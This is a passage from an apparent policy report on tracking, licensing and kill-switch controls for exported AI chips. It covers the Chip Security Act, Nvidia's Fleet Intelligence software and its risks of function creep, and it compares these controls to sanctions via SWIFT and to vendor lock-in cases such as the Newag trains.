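Congress has moved away from disabling chips, at least in the bill's wording. The first Senate version told the Commerce and Defense Departments to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Critics argued in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* that this would in effect lead to a kill switch. Huizenga's text omits that instruction and adds a clause that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct" the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as kill switches and geofencing (limits on where a chip will work). The clause also covers location checks that would need physical changes to the hardware.

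This protection is weaker than a ban. Congress has not directed the Secretary to require a kill switch, but the Secretary is not plainly barred from choosing to require one. The text also directs the department to study stronger mechanisms within two years, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and lets it require those it considers appropriate. A court might still conclude that Congress named kill switches because it did not want them, but the word "prohibit" would have left much less room for dispute.

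Huizenga's text leaves more room for new uses of the data. The Secretary may keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and may require anyone who designs, sells, ships or guards the chips to supply the information. The text doesn't restrict what the government may use the record for, name the agencies that may consult it or set a date for deleting old entries. It does apply the confidentiality provision of the 2018 export control law, which mainly protects company information from public release.

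The Secretary could also change which countries and companies face the strictest checks. A destination of concern is a country under an American arms embargo or "any other country determined by the Secretary". The required mechanism may vary by region and by company, and the Secretary may consider "foreign policy objectives" as well as the risk of smuggling. Commerce could demand constant location checks from data centres in one country and accept an annual visit in another, partly for diplomatic reasons. Buyers would have reason to worry about such differences, though they would not count as function creep because the bill would openly permit them.

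Supporters of the bill have already suggested another use for the record. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that Commerce should be required to keep it, partly because it could later help verify an international AI treaty. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, also complains that the bill's deadlines are too long. The department could take two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to require them, so if the bill became law this month, those mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2030.

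### Where the bill stands

The bill had broad support before the Nvidia scandal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). By July, senators planned to attach it and two other chip export bills to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (Senator Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)). All three were in the Senate's version by early November, when their sponsors cited the scandal as they urged House and Senate negotiators to keep them (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)).

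On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, gave the last approval needed to include the bills in the final defence package. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites unnamed people who said the bills had changed little in negotiations. As of 4 December, the package still had to be published and passed by both chambers. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but the final wording on disablement and records could still differ from Huizenga's June text.

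### Operating licences and the December hearings

Foster plans to go further by proposing a law next year that would require licences to operate advanced chips and make each chip verify its licence before connecting, Infobae reports. The Chip Security Act would let the government locate chips but not disable those that smugglers had diverted. Foster's plan would help to close that gap, which makes it an example of the enforcement-need slope that Volokh described.

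The plan is still only an announcement. It would need chips that enforce licences against a determined owner, and Ansari said in a survey of chip controls that this required further research. But Foster will have a more favourable House from January, when his party takes control, and he says the Megaspeed affair has increased his colleagues' support for tracking.

Hearings in early December put more pressure on Nvidia but settled little about the tracking. Huang testified behind closed doors to leaders of two House committees on 1 December, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, followed on 2 December. Huang appeared in public before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Nvidia counted about 15 hours of questions to Huang and 10 hours of testimony from Teter, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says Huang Faced About 15 Hours of Congressional Questioning* (2026).

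According to Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang acknowledged at the closed session that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied (WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026)). Meeks added that Huang did not specifically say the chips were Nvidia's. After Teter's testimony, the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, said Nvidia's controls had been more suitable for a maker of video-game chips (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)).

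Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Global Times, *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy*, 2026). Nvidia had presented the same product as a maintenance tool a year earlier and again in May. Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Meeks plans more public hearings once Democrats control the House.

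### Is this function creep?

Measured against the five kinds of expansion, the software has changed in every respect except its powers.

| Kind of expansion | As Nvidia announced it in December 2025 | After the announcement of 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New purposes | Keeping data centres running well | Enforcing export controls as well |
| New targets | Customers who chose to join | Neoclouds outside the United States, whether or not they want to join |
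| New users | Nvidia and the customer | BIS as well, through its audits |
| New powers | Reading data, with no ability to stop a chip | No change |
| Compulsion | Optional | Required for neoclouds outside the United States |

Enforcing export controls may have been part of Nvidia's plan from the beginning, in which case Nvidia carried out that plan in stages and this is not function creep. The press reported the anti-smuggling use in the month Nvidia announced the software, and the location check already existed by then. Huang's statement to the Senate also supports this reading.

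But Nvidia did not present the software to its customers that way. Those who relied on its December and May announcements had accepted a maintenance service. The public evidence does not show whether Nvidia already intended to use the software against smuggling or decided to do so only when the Megaspeed scandal broke. If it already intended to, the better complaint is that it concealed a purpose, rather than that the purpose changed.

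The objection is weaker against the change from optional to mandatory use. Reports in December 2025 called the software optional, and none said that Nvidia planned to make it mandatory. Nvidia had also argued that such software was acceptable partly because customers could refuse it. Neoclouds outside the United States had that choice for less than a year.

Even this change only partly fits Koops's definition of function creep. Nvidia announced it publicly, so it was hardly imperceptible, and many people would consider it a reasonable response to smuggling. But Nvidia did not acknowledge that it had made consent a condition in 2025 and was now dropping that condition for some customers. The affected companies, all foreign, also had no vote in Congress and no public consultation like the one the Chip Security Act would require.

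The case is weaker evidence that building a control early makes new uses more likely. Nvidia had already built Fleet Intelligence and was running it on more than 100,000 GPUs, which certainly made the requirement cheap to meet, as the cost-lowering slope predicts. But Congress was about to require checks on exported chips anyway, and Nvidia might have developed a tracking tool for that purpose without it.

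Nothing in this history yet shows trade coercion. BIS audits for smuggled chips help enforce export rules that already apply to those chips, and there is no public sign that any government has used Fleet Intelligence data to win a trade concession or punish a country in an unrelated dispute. But the requirement was only four days old on 4 December, so there was little time for such use to appear.

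Fleet Intelligence also differs from the controls that governments might prepare for an AI crisis. It is software that customers run on their servers, and it has no dormant hardware feature that a keyholder could activate. A neocloud that refused to run it might lose access to new chips or come under investigation, but the chips it already owned would keep working. Under an operating licence like the one Foster proposes, a refusal could stop those chips too.

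## Could chip controls become a tool of trade coercion or sanctions?

A government can already pressure a foreign buyer by denying it more AI chips. Chip-level controls could extend that pressure to the chips the buyer already owns. A government might use them for sanctions, economic penalties for conduct it objects to, such as a weapons programme. It might also use them for trade coercion, threatening or causing economic harm to win a concession that may have nothing to do with chips. Location reporting alone would make either kind of pressure more precise, and the ability to stop chips from working would make it far quicker.

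### What a sales ban leaves running

Suppose data centres in one country run 100,000 American AI chips. Each chip lasts five years, and their ages are evenly spread. If the United States bans further sales and nobody smuggles in replacements, the country loses 20,000 chips a year, or 20% of its original stock.

Now suppose each chip needs a 30-day operating licence, and the expiry dates are staggered so that about 3,333 licences lapse every day. If the keyholder refuses all renewals, every chip stops within 30 days.

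| Time since the decision | Chips still running under a sales ban | Chips still running if the keyholder refuses renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | About 99,200 | 50,000 |
| 30 days | About 98,400 | None |
| 1 year | 80,000 | None |
| 2½ years | 50,000 | None |
| 5 years | None | None |

A sales ban does more harm than the table suggests, because it also prevents growth. If the country had planned to buy 50,000 chips in the first year, the ban would leave it with 80,000 at the end of that year instead of 130,000, or 38% fewer than planned. But it would have time to ration computing power, look for another supplier or negotiate. Chatham House argues that developers can partly make up for scarce hardware with more efficient algorithms, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, but this doesn't help a country whose chips have all stopped working.

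Refusing a licence also does no lasting damage. The keyholder can single out one company or building and restart the chips the day the owner gives in. That makes a threat easier to carry out and to withdraw.

With staggered one-year licences, a refusal would stop only about 8,200 of the 100,000 chips in the first 30 days. The example also assumes that owners cannot bypass the licence, but nobody has yet built hardware that could stop a determined owner from doing so. A weaker version might arrive sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a regulator-issued licence that a firmware update could deliver. It estimates that existing chips with certain fairly common security features could support the scheme within a year.

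Suppliers of advanced equipment have some power after a sale even without such a licence. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* discusses the F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly. Despite rumours, the jet has no kill switch, but it depends on maintenance, software updates and intelligence that the United States could withhold. An AI chip needs much less support. Without new drivers it would keep doing its existing work, though it would miss security fixes and might not run newer software. An operating licence would therefore give the supplier faster and more complete leverage than withholding support does.

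### What location data would add

Location data could make a sales ban harder to evade, although it would not by itself disable any of the 100,000 chips. Suppose 20,000 chips wear out each year and smugglers replace 10,000 of them from neighbouring countries. The country's stock then falls by 10% a year. If location checks exposed most of the dealers involved and cut smuggling to 2,000 chips a year, the stock would fall by 18%.

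The data would also show how much a country depends on American chips. A negotiator who knew that a single company ran 60,000 of the 100,000 would know where a threat would hurt most. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (Hodgkins, Petrie and colleagues, 2025) discusses mechanisms that could also report how much computing went into training and how an owner had connected the chips. With that information, a supplier could probably tell a data centre that trains large AI models from one that runs ordinary business software.

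Officials might not need their own database, because the US government could subpoena location data from exporters, as Kellerman points out. The Treasury used subpoenas to get records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions.

### Watching and cutting off

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how governments use commercial networks to apply pressure. Companies tend to route their business through a few hubs, because a shared system is cheaper and becomes more useful as more people join it. A government with authority over a hub can then exploit everyone else's dependence on it, although the companies that built the hub did not intend this.

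Farrell and Newman identify two ways a government can use its control of a hub. In the panopticon effect, the government collects information that passes through the hub. In the chokepoint effect, it cuts an opponent off from the hub or penalises those who use it.

To collect data through a hub or cut other countries off from it, a government needs legal or physical control of the hub, as well as domestic laws and institutions that let officials use it. The United States had plenty of access to internet data but rarely tried to cut other countries off from American internet companies, because it had few legal tools for doing so and believed that an open internet served its commercial interests and spread democracy. Control of a hub does not always lead a government to use it as a chokepoint.

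Ordinary chip sales do not fit this theory well. Farrell and Newman distinguish network power from a simpler kind of dependence, in which a country relies on one supplier and has no substitute. Buyers of AI chips today are mostly in that simpler position, since a chip they already own doesn't need the seller's permission to run. An operating licence would create a hub that chips don't otherwise need, because every chip would have to keep renewing its permission with the same issuer. Regular location checks would also create a hub, but it could only collect information and could not stop a chip.

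### How governments came to use SWIFT

A group of European and American banks set up SWIFT in 1973 because telegrams and telex were slow and insecure. It began carrying messages in 1977 for roughly 500 firms in 22 countries. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and leaving it had become impractical for almost any large bank.

In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked to see SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone company, and that investigators should ask the banks. It resisted such requests for the rest of the decade.

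After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT for data to track terrorists' money. SWIFT could not easily refuse, because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The programme stayed secret until the press revealed it in 2006. European politicians protested, but the European Union eventually accepted the arrangement, partly because the United States shared what it found.

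This is a clear case of function creep as Koops defines it. A commercial messaging system gained a new purpose and a new user, and for almost five years the public had no chance to object. The new use may still have been justified. The European Commission later called the programme an important and efficient tool against terrorism.

Governments first used SWIFT as a chokepoint in 2012. That January an American pressure group urged SWIFT to stop serving Iranian banks, and in February a Senate committee approved language that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself. In March the European Union prohibited SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks under sanctions. SWIFT's chief executive said disconnecting banks was unprecedented for the organisation. Iran then made reconnection a priority in the talks that led to the 2015 agreement on its nuclear programme, so Western governments could offer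 to reverse the cut-off.

Farrell and Newman thought that the United States and the European Union had needed each other in 2012, because SWIFT was in Belgium and exposed to the laws of both. But the two disagreed after President Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018. SWIFT disconnected important Iranian institutions under the threat of American sanctions, although it said it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Sharing a chip control's keys among allies may likewise fail to restrain its use.

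In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Union barred seven Russian banks from SWIFT. It initially spared Sberbank and Gazprombank, which handled most payments for Russian oil and gas, because European countries still needed the fuel. Sberbank lost access that June.

SWIFT's history is therefore better evidence that chip controls could become a tool of sanctions than that they could become a tool of trade coercion. Over two decades, governments used the network against terrorism, a nuclear programme and an invasion. None of the cut-offs was meant to win a tariff dispute. The surveillance also began more than ten years before the first cut-off, so a chip-tracking scheme that had caused no harm in its first few years could still be put to other uses later.

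An American chip licence might be subject to fewer checks than SWIFT was. If an American company issued the licences from the United States, Washington would not need Europe's consent to stop a renewal. The United States has recently been more willing to bargain with its chip export controls than it was with SWIFT, as when it traded the affiliates rule for rare earths.

### Goods and services cut off after sale

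In 2022 Russian soldiers reportedly took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. According to DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022), GPS tracking located the machines in Chechnya, about 1,100 kilometres away, and a remote lock prevented the thieves from starting the combine harvesters.

The evidence for this story is thin and comes mainly from one person who spoke to CNN. CTV News, which carried CNN's report, describes this source as a Ukrainian businessman in the area. Väderstad, the Swedish company that made some of the stolen equipment, also said the machines were locked. According to The Drive's *John Deere tractors stolen by Russia in Ukraine remotely disabled*, the reports do not identify who locked them.

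If the story is right, it shows that a remote control can work across a border and against people backed by an army. The lock was there to defeat thieves, so this use of it was not function creep. Many manufacturers offer such locks, and insurers recommend tracking. The locked machines still had some value, because the thieves could sell them for parts, and some experts thought a hacker might get them running again.

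The closest equivalent in chip controls would be disabling smuggled chips, which few honest buyers would mind. But the same mechanism could also disable a lawful owner's chips if the owner's government fell out with the government of whoever controls the mechanism. Whether it is used only on smuggled chips depends entirely on who may give the command and under what rules.

A dispute at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague involved a lawful customer. In February 2025 President Trump issued an order that accused the court of illegal and unfounded actions against the United States and Israel and sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's e-mail account.

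Microsoft disputed this. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. His statement concerned the court as an institution, not Khan's own account. Microsoft said it had stayed in contact with the court while the account was being disconnected, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*.

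Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, went further before the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee in February 2026. He said that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to cut Khan off, and that the court could switch its own users on and off (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, so his original answer is no longer reliable evidence of who made the decision.

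Both sides agree that an American sanction led to Khan losing his account, though in Milward's version the court disconnected its own prosecutor. US companies are generally forbidden to provide services to people and organisations under American sanctions. No official had to redesign Microsoft's e-mail service or announce a new purpose for it.

Chip licences could become a sanctions tool in the same way. Suppose an American company renews a foreign data centre's chip licences every 30 days, and the Treasury then sanctions the data centre's owner. The company would probably have to treat each renewal as a prohibited service, unless the government made an exception. BIS already treats some software licence keys as exports, which could give officials a second reason to block the renewal. Without renewal, the chips would stop working within a month, even if the legislators who approved the licences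 had thought only about AI emergencies.

### Controls as part of a bargain

A government could also use chip controls in negotiations before a sale, by offering chips to buyers who accept the controls. CNAS (2024) proposed that the Commerce Department define security and governance features and exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions. This could be a good deal for a buyer who would otherwise get no chips. The exporter would have some assurance against smuggling, and the chip maker would have a reason to pay for developing the features.

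Other proposals would offer the chips themselves as a reward. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States use chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states", countries that might align with either Washington or Beijing. It also called for a stronger effort against chip smuggling to China. Location checks would suit both aims, since a country could agree to them in exchange for a larger allocation.

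A condition on chip sales is ordinary trade policy if both sides understand what the control is for. The risk comes later, when the supplier wants something else. The buyer could have walked away before the purchase, but by then it has built data centres around chips that need the supplier's continuing approval. If the original contract does not say when the supplier may refuse to renew that approval, the supplier can ask for a concession at each renewal.

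Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether chip controls have become a tool of trade coercion or sanctions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected many details of the chip deals that the Trump administration was negotiating with Gulf states to stay secret, and it thought the governments might settle some of them only while carrying out the agreements. It suggested judging the deals by the number of chips, the main beneficiaries, the security measures and the concessions. A public summary could show that a country had accepted location checks but leave out what would happen if it later refused a request.

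American law might not rule out using chip controls for trade coercion or sanctions. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* says the 2025 version of the Chip Security Act contained language authorising unspecified mechanisms for any national security or foreign policy objective that the Commerce Secretary approved. Winning a trade concession could count as a foreign policy objective. Huizenga's later version still lets the Secretary consider foreign policy when setting requirements.

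### What would make a supplier hesitate

Shutting off one customer's chips would alarm every other customer. Suppose a company sells 20,000 chips a year to the target country and 400,000 elsewhere. If a shut-off frightened the other buyers into cutting their orders by 10%, the company would lose 40,000 sales, twice its sales to the target country. Milward told the British committee that Microsoft would not have a business for long if it willingly cut off its customers. That is believable, but it doesn't cover a case in which the law compels the company to cut them off.

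Companies sometimes give up part of a market to avoid weakening a product. CPO Magazine reports that Apple disabled a cloud encryption feature in Britain in 2025 rather than build a back door that the government had secretly demanded. A chip maker could similarly refuse to sell chips with an off-switch in one market, but it could not easily refuse to comply with an American law that covered all its exports.

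The mere suspicion of a control has already caused trouble for Nvidia. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged back doors in the H20, its chip for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims by unnamed American experts that the chip could reveal its location or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied the claims, and no public evidence supports them. The summons came weeks after Washington had decided to allow H20 sales again, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS argues that the more buyers associate American chips with built-in enforcement, the more room competitors have to offer alternatives that buyers trust.

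China's later behaviour is consistent with that argument but does not prove it. In September 2025 the press reported that the same regulator had told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia's data-centre sales in China have since almost disappeared, but American export restrictions contributed. China also wanted to help its own chip makers, above all Huawei, regardless of what Nvidia put in its products. The back-door allegation may have been partly a pretext for a policy Beijing already favoured.

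Competition also limits American power over some chip buyers more than others. CPO Magazine describes Huawei's chips as similar in capability to Nvidia's H20, so buyers who need an H20 may have an alternative, but those who need Nvidia's best chips may not. The threat of losing customers is therefore likely to protect buyers of ordinary chips sooner than buyers of the most advanced ones.

European governments have become more worried about this dependence, but they cannot end it soon. At the hearing in London, the committee's chairman, Liam Byrne, said that the White House currently preferred to use tariffs to apply pressure, and asked whether it might suspend cloud services next. Another member, Charlie Maynard, noted that Trump had threatened eight NATO allies with tariffs over Greenland the month before. In April 2026 Chatham House advised US-aligned countries to be careful about entrusting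 their security to AI systems they do not control, and to spread their digital infrastructure among like-minded states.

Milward tried to reassure the committee by saying that Microsoft's British data centres were not on wheels. He also said that the company would defend government customers in American courts, and that one of its services could run certain workloads for a time while disconnected. The data centres' location would offer little protection against an operating licence, since a chip can stop working without leaving the building. Running disconnected would help more, because it gives the customer time, much as a longer licence would.

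At the same hearing, Microsoft and CoreWeave, an American neocloud, said they would keep building data centres in Britain even though a technology agreement between the British and American governments was suspended. These projects give Britain more computing capacity but also make it more dependent on American suppliers.

Making more chips at home is a slow alternative, as Europe's attempt shows. Kellerman reports that the European Union's Chips Act committed €43 billion to raising Europe's share of world chip production from 10% to 20% by 2030, but that estimates put it on course for only 11.7%. That figure covers all chips, and Europe has even less that could replace Nvidia's AI chips.

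Replacing software can be quicker. After the dispute over Khan's e-mail, the ICC reportedly decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source product (Scottish Legal News, *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*). At the time, the Trump administration was thought to be considering sanctions on the whole court. The court could switch because another product did the same job.

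Even a software alternative may fail if the old hub remains valuable. In 2019 France, Germany and Britain created INSTEX, a payment channel meant to let European companies trade with Iran despite American sanctions. It completed only one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. European companies did far more business in the United States than in Iran, and few would risk losing their American business.

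The Gulf states have so far bargained for American chips rather than turning away from them. The UAE made its 2025 investment commitment knowing that the United States could restrict later deliveries. For a country that wants the most powerful chips quickly and has money to invest, accepting conditions may be better than waiting for another supplier. The agreement shows that some buyers will tolerate American leverage, but it doesn't show that they would accept an off-switch.

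Some customers could retaliate, as China did with its limits on rare-earth exports. Europe could withhold the extreme ultraviolet machines used to produce the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. That would also hurt Europe, which buys many of the chips made with them, so the threat might not be credible in a minor dispute. Most other countries that buy AI chips control nothing comparable. A supplier using its controls for trade coercion would face the least risk with a small country that has no good substitute for the chips and little that the supplier needs.

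## Could chip makers use the same controls to lock in customers?

Chip makers could use many of the same controls to lock customers in by making it costly to switch suppliers, resell equipment or have somebody else repair it. Hardware companies have already tied processors to one brand of server and charged customers to unlock functions already built into chips they had bought. Some of these attempts failed because customers would not pay or found a way round the lock. A government mandate might add little to what chip makers can do technically, but it could make their locks easier to defend and harder to avoid.

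### How governance features become commercial ones

The security researcher Rohlf (2024) finds chip-level governance very similar to digital rights management (DRM) in design, enforcement and implementation. Publishers use DRM to control films, music and e-books after they sell them.

Signed firmware comes first, because the other controls depend on it. If a chip runs only firmware signed by its maker, a smuggler cannot delete a location check, but an honest owner also cannot install firmware from a repair company or a rival. If the chip also refuses older versions, a common defence against known security flaws, the owner cannot undo an update that removes a feature.

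An export agency could use attestation, which identifies each chip, to check that a chip is still with its declared buyer. The chip's maker could use the same control to learn that the chip has a new owner, and then refuse that owner updates or support. A maker that charges different prices in different countries could use location checks to identify dealers who buy chips where they are cheap and resell them where they are expensive.

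Operating licences give chip makers the most commercial options. If a licence counts operations, the maker could use it to bill by the amount of computing. It could also sell features separately or charge for transferring the licence to a new owner. Suppose a data centre buys a chip for $30,000 and expects to resell it for $10,000 after three years, a net cost of $20,000. If the maker charges $4,000 to transfer the licence, a second buyer will pay only about $6,000 for the chip, and the first owner's net cost rises to $24,000. The maker earns $4,000 from someone else's sale without changing its list price. It could also end competition from its own used chips by refusing all transfers.

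A chip maker can use these controls to lock in customers only if it holds the right cryptographic keys. If a government agency alone issued operating licences, the maker could not charge for renewing them. But the maker would probably still sign the firmware that checks the licences, and it could add commercial conditions to that firmware.

### A processor tied to one brand of server

AMD's Platform Secure Boot protects servers against malware hidden in their firmware. AMD told ServeTheHome, a website that reviews servers, that its processors leave the factory unlocked and will work on any manufacturer's circuit board. If a server manufacturer turns the feature on, its board burns one-time fuses that bind the processor to the manufacturer's firmware signing key, and the processor then works only on boards that use the same key.

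ServeTheHome discovered the effect in 2018, when a processor it had tried in a Dell server no longer worked in its other test machines. Dell acknowledged the trade-off in ServeTheHome's *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost*, but said few customers would want to move an old processor to another brand of server and it preferred to err on the side of security.

The lock affects later owners most. Recyclers often break up old servers and sell the processors separately, but nobody can tell by looking whether a processor's fuses have blown. ServeTheHome expected the lock to create more electronic waste, while Dell pointed to its recycling programmes.

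There is little evidence that AMD designed the feature to lock in customers. After speaking to manufacturers and several large customers, ServeTheHome concluded that the first buyers of these servers wanted the extra security and that AMD was not trying to harm the used market. But the same protection may not have required locking the processor. HPE, another server manufacturer, told the site that it puts the equivalent key in its own management chip, so the processor can still be moved to another server.

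The lock, which large server buyers had wanted, has since spread to customers who had not asked for it. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs* describes a customer who bought several Lenovo workstations and only then found that their processors would work only in Lenovo systems. Tom's Hardware's *Lenovo Using PSB on Threadripper and EPYC Systems To Reduce CPU Tampering* presents the lock as a deterrent to theft, although a thief could still sell the processor to another Lenovo owner. Lenovo later extended the lock to desktop computers, according to ServeTheHome's *Lenovo Vendor Locking Ryzen-based Systems with AMD PSB*.

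### Limits that a seller can change after the sale

In 2021 Nvidia began selling gaming graphics cards that detected certain kinds of cryptocurrency mining and roughly halved the speed of that mining. Nvidia wanted to discourage miners from buying the cards and leave more for gamers, according to KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver*. It also had a commercial interest, since it was launching a separate line of processors for miners at the same time.

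Miners gradually worked around the limiter, and by May 2022 they could remove it completely. A new driver then restored the limit, as Guru3D's *NVIDIA re-enables LHR on its graphics cards with new driver* reported, but miners could keep using the old one. That October, Nvidia removed the limiter with another driver. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) notes that the release notes did not mention the change, and suggests that Nvidia wanted to clear unsold stock. Digital Trends also considered a more innocent explanation, that mining no longer mattered. Ethereum, the main cryptocurrency people mined on graphics cards, had stopped using mining the month before.

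The limiter restricted one lawful use of a product that customers owned, and Nvidia could strengthen or remove the restriction without their agreement. Miners avoided the restriction by using old drivers, which still worked with the cards. An AI chip that rejected old firmware or required a new licence every month would prevent this workaround.

Intel On Demand charged customers to unlock functions in two generations of Xeon server processors, including circuits that speed up data transfer and encryption, and a security feature that isolates sensitive data. Customers could pay once for permanent activation or pay for metered use. Intel said this gave them flexibility, because they could buy a cheaper processor and add functions later. Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand* describes how an administrator activated functions by reading the processor's unique identification number, downloading an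 activation key and installing it through the server's management software. An operating licence for an AI chip would need much the same system, with an expiry date and better protection against tampering.

The scheme never became popular. Large cloud companies saw little sense in paying again for silicon they had already bought, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Data Streaming Accelerator*. TechSpot's *Intel has abandoned controversial demand processor technology* reported that Intel closed the project's public code repository to changes on 10 November 2025, and HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* found no sign of the scheme in the newer Xeon 6 processors. The press inferred from this that Intel had abandoned the scheme. An earlier Intel scheme, which sold codes to unlock extra memory and speed in a cheap desktop processor, also ended quickly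 after a hostile reception, according to TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement*.

### The Polish trains

The most serious allegation of lock-in concerns the Impuls, a train built by the Polish manufacturer Newag and used by several regional railways. Worth points out in *NEWAG's digital sabotage of Koleje Dolnośląskie (Dolny Śląsk) trains* that manufacturers compete with independent workshops to maintain such trains. One of these workshops, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), serviced several Impuls trains and then could not start them.

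RAILTARGET reported that more than half of one railway's trains were out of service, so the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements. SPS faced contractual penalties of several thousand złoty a day. Newag said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but no such system appeared in the 20,000 pages of documentation. SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to examine the software.

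Dragon Sector reported several conditions that would stop a train. Some trains locked after standing still for a set time, 21 days in one case. Others locked when satellite positioning placed them at rival workshops. Radio Kraków reported in *Nie cichnie afera wokół firmy NEWAG* that the stay had to last ten days. One train locked on 21 November and 21 December each year and unlocked at the start of the following month. Woźniak notes in *Newag admits* that the November date matched maintenance an independent workshop had planned for 2021.

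Newag denies programming any such locks and told Woźniak that its source code contained no such function. It suggested at various times that competitors or the researchers had tampered with the trains, but it states in its own lawsuit that Dragon Sector did not install modified software. Poland's national computer emergency team considered the researchers' conclusions credible. Newag says that an expert it commissioned from a scientific institution found no evidence of the locks (wPolityce.pl's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki*). The researchers' account explains more of the known facts, including the odd dates, but SPS hired the researchers and Newag hired the expert, so neither examination was independent.

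Newag is suing SPS and members of Dragon Sector in two courts. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) reports that Newag wants more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, mainly for damage to its reputation. Both suits were still under way in May 2026, and the press had reported no verdict. Newag had also asked parliament to lift the immunity of Paulina Matysiak, a member who had spoken about the trains, so that it could take her to court.

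Newag's safety argument has commercial consequences, whoever programmed the alleged locks. Newag's *Biala ksiega chronologia* (2025) says that if anyone has interfered with a train's control system, the train should leave service until a holder of the software licence has checked it. This precaution is reasonable if the interference was dangerous, but it would also make an independent workshop depend on Newag, its competitor, or on someone Newag had licensed, to return a train to service. A chip maker could similarly argue that after any outside repair, only its own engineers could certify that the chip's governance features still worked.

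### What Ross Anderson predicted

Computer scientists had a similar argument in the early 2000s. Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft had founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance in 1999 to add a security chip to personal computers. The chip would let someone elsewhere check what software a computer had loaded, a feature called remote attestation. Microsoft planned a more ambitious system, called Palladium, that would run programs in a protected area the user could not alter.

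Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, became one of the best-known critics of trusted computing. In his *"Trusted Computing" Frequently Asked Questions*, first published in 2002, he argued that the technology would mainly give software companies power over their customers. For example, a word processor could encrypt documents so that no rival program could open them, making it expensive for a company with years of files to switch. Software companies could also rent out programs that stopped working when the customer stopped paying. Anderson also warned that courts or government agencies might take over the remote control of a computer without its owner's knowledge.

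David Safford of IBM replied that critics had confused the security chip with Palladium and DRM. He wrote that the chip did not control what software could run and that the owner could turn it off. It was also poorly suited to DRM because its designers had not protected it against an owner with physical access.

Safford's description was more accurate for personal computers. Microsoft dropped most of Palladium. Security chips became common, and Windows 11 has officially required one since 2021. But most owners can still install another operating system, and rival word processors can still open Microsoft's documents. Software rental did become normal, though mainly through online accounts rather than security chips. Anderson's predictions were more accurate for phones and game consoles. Consoles normally run only software that their makers have approved, and many banking apps won't run on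 Android phones that fail an attestation check.

The outcome depended less on the security chip than on who controlled the rest of the product. Many companies made computers and software that had to work together, whereas one company designed the whole console. Nvidia's AI systems are closer to the console in this respect, since Nvidia designs the chips, signs their firmware and supplies much of the software. But customers write and run their own programs on these systems, as they do on computers.

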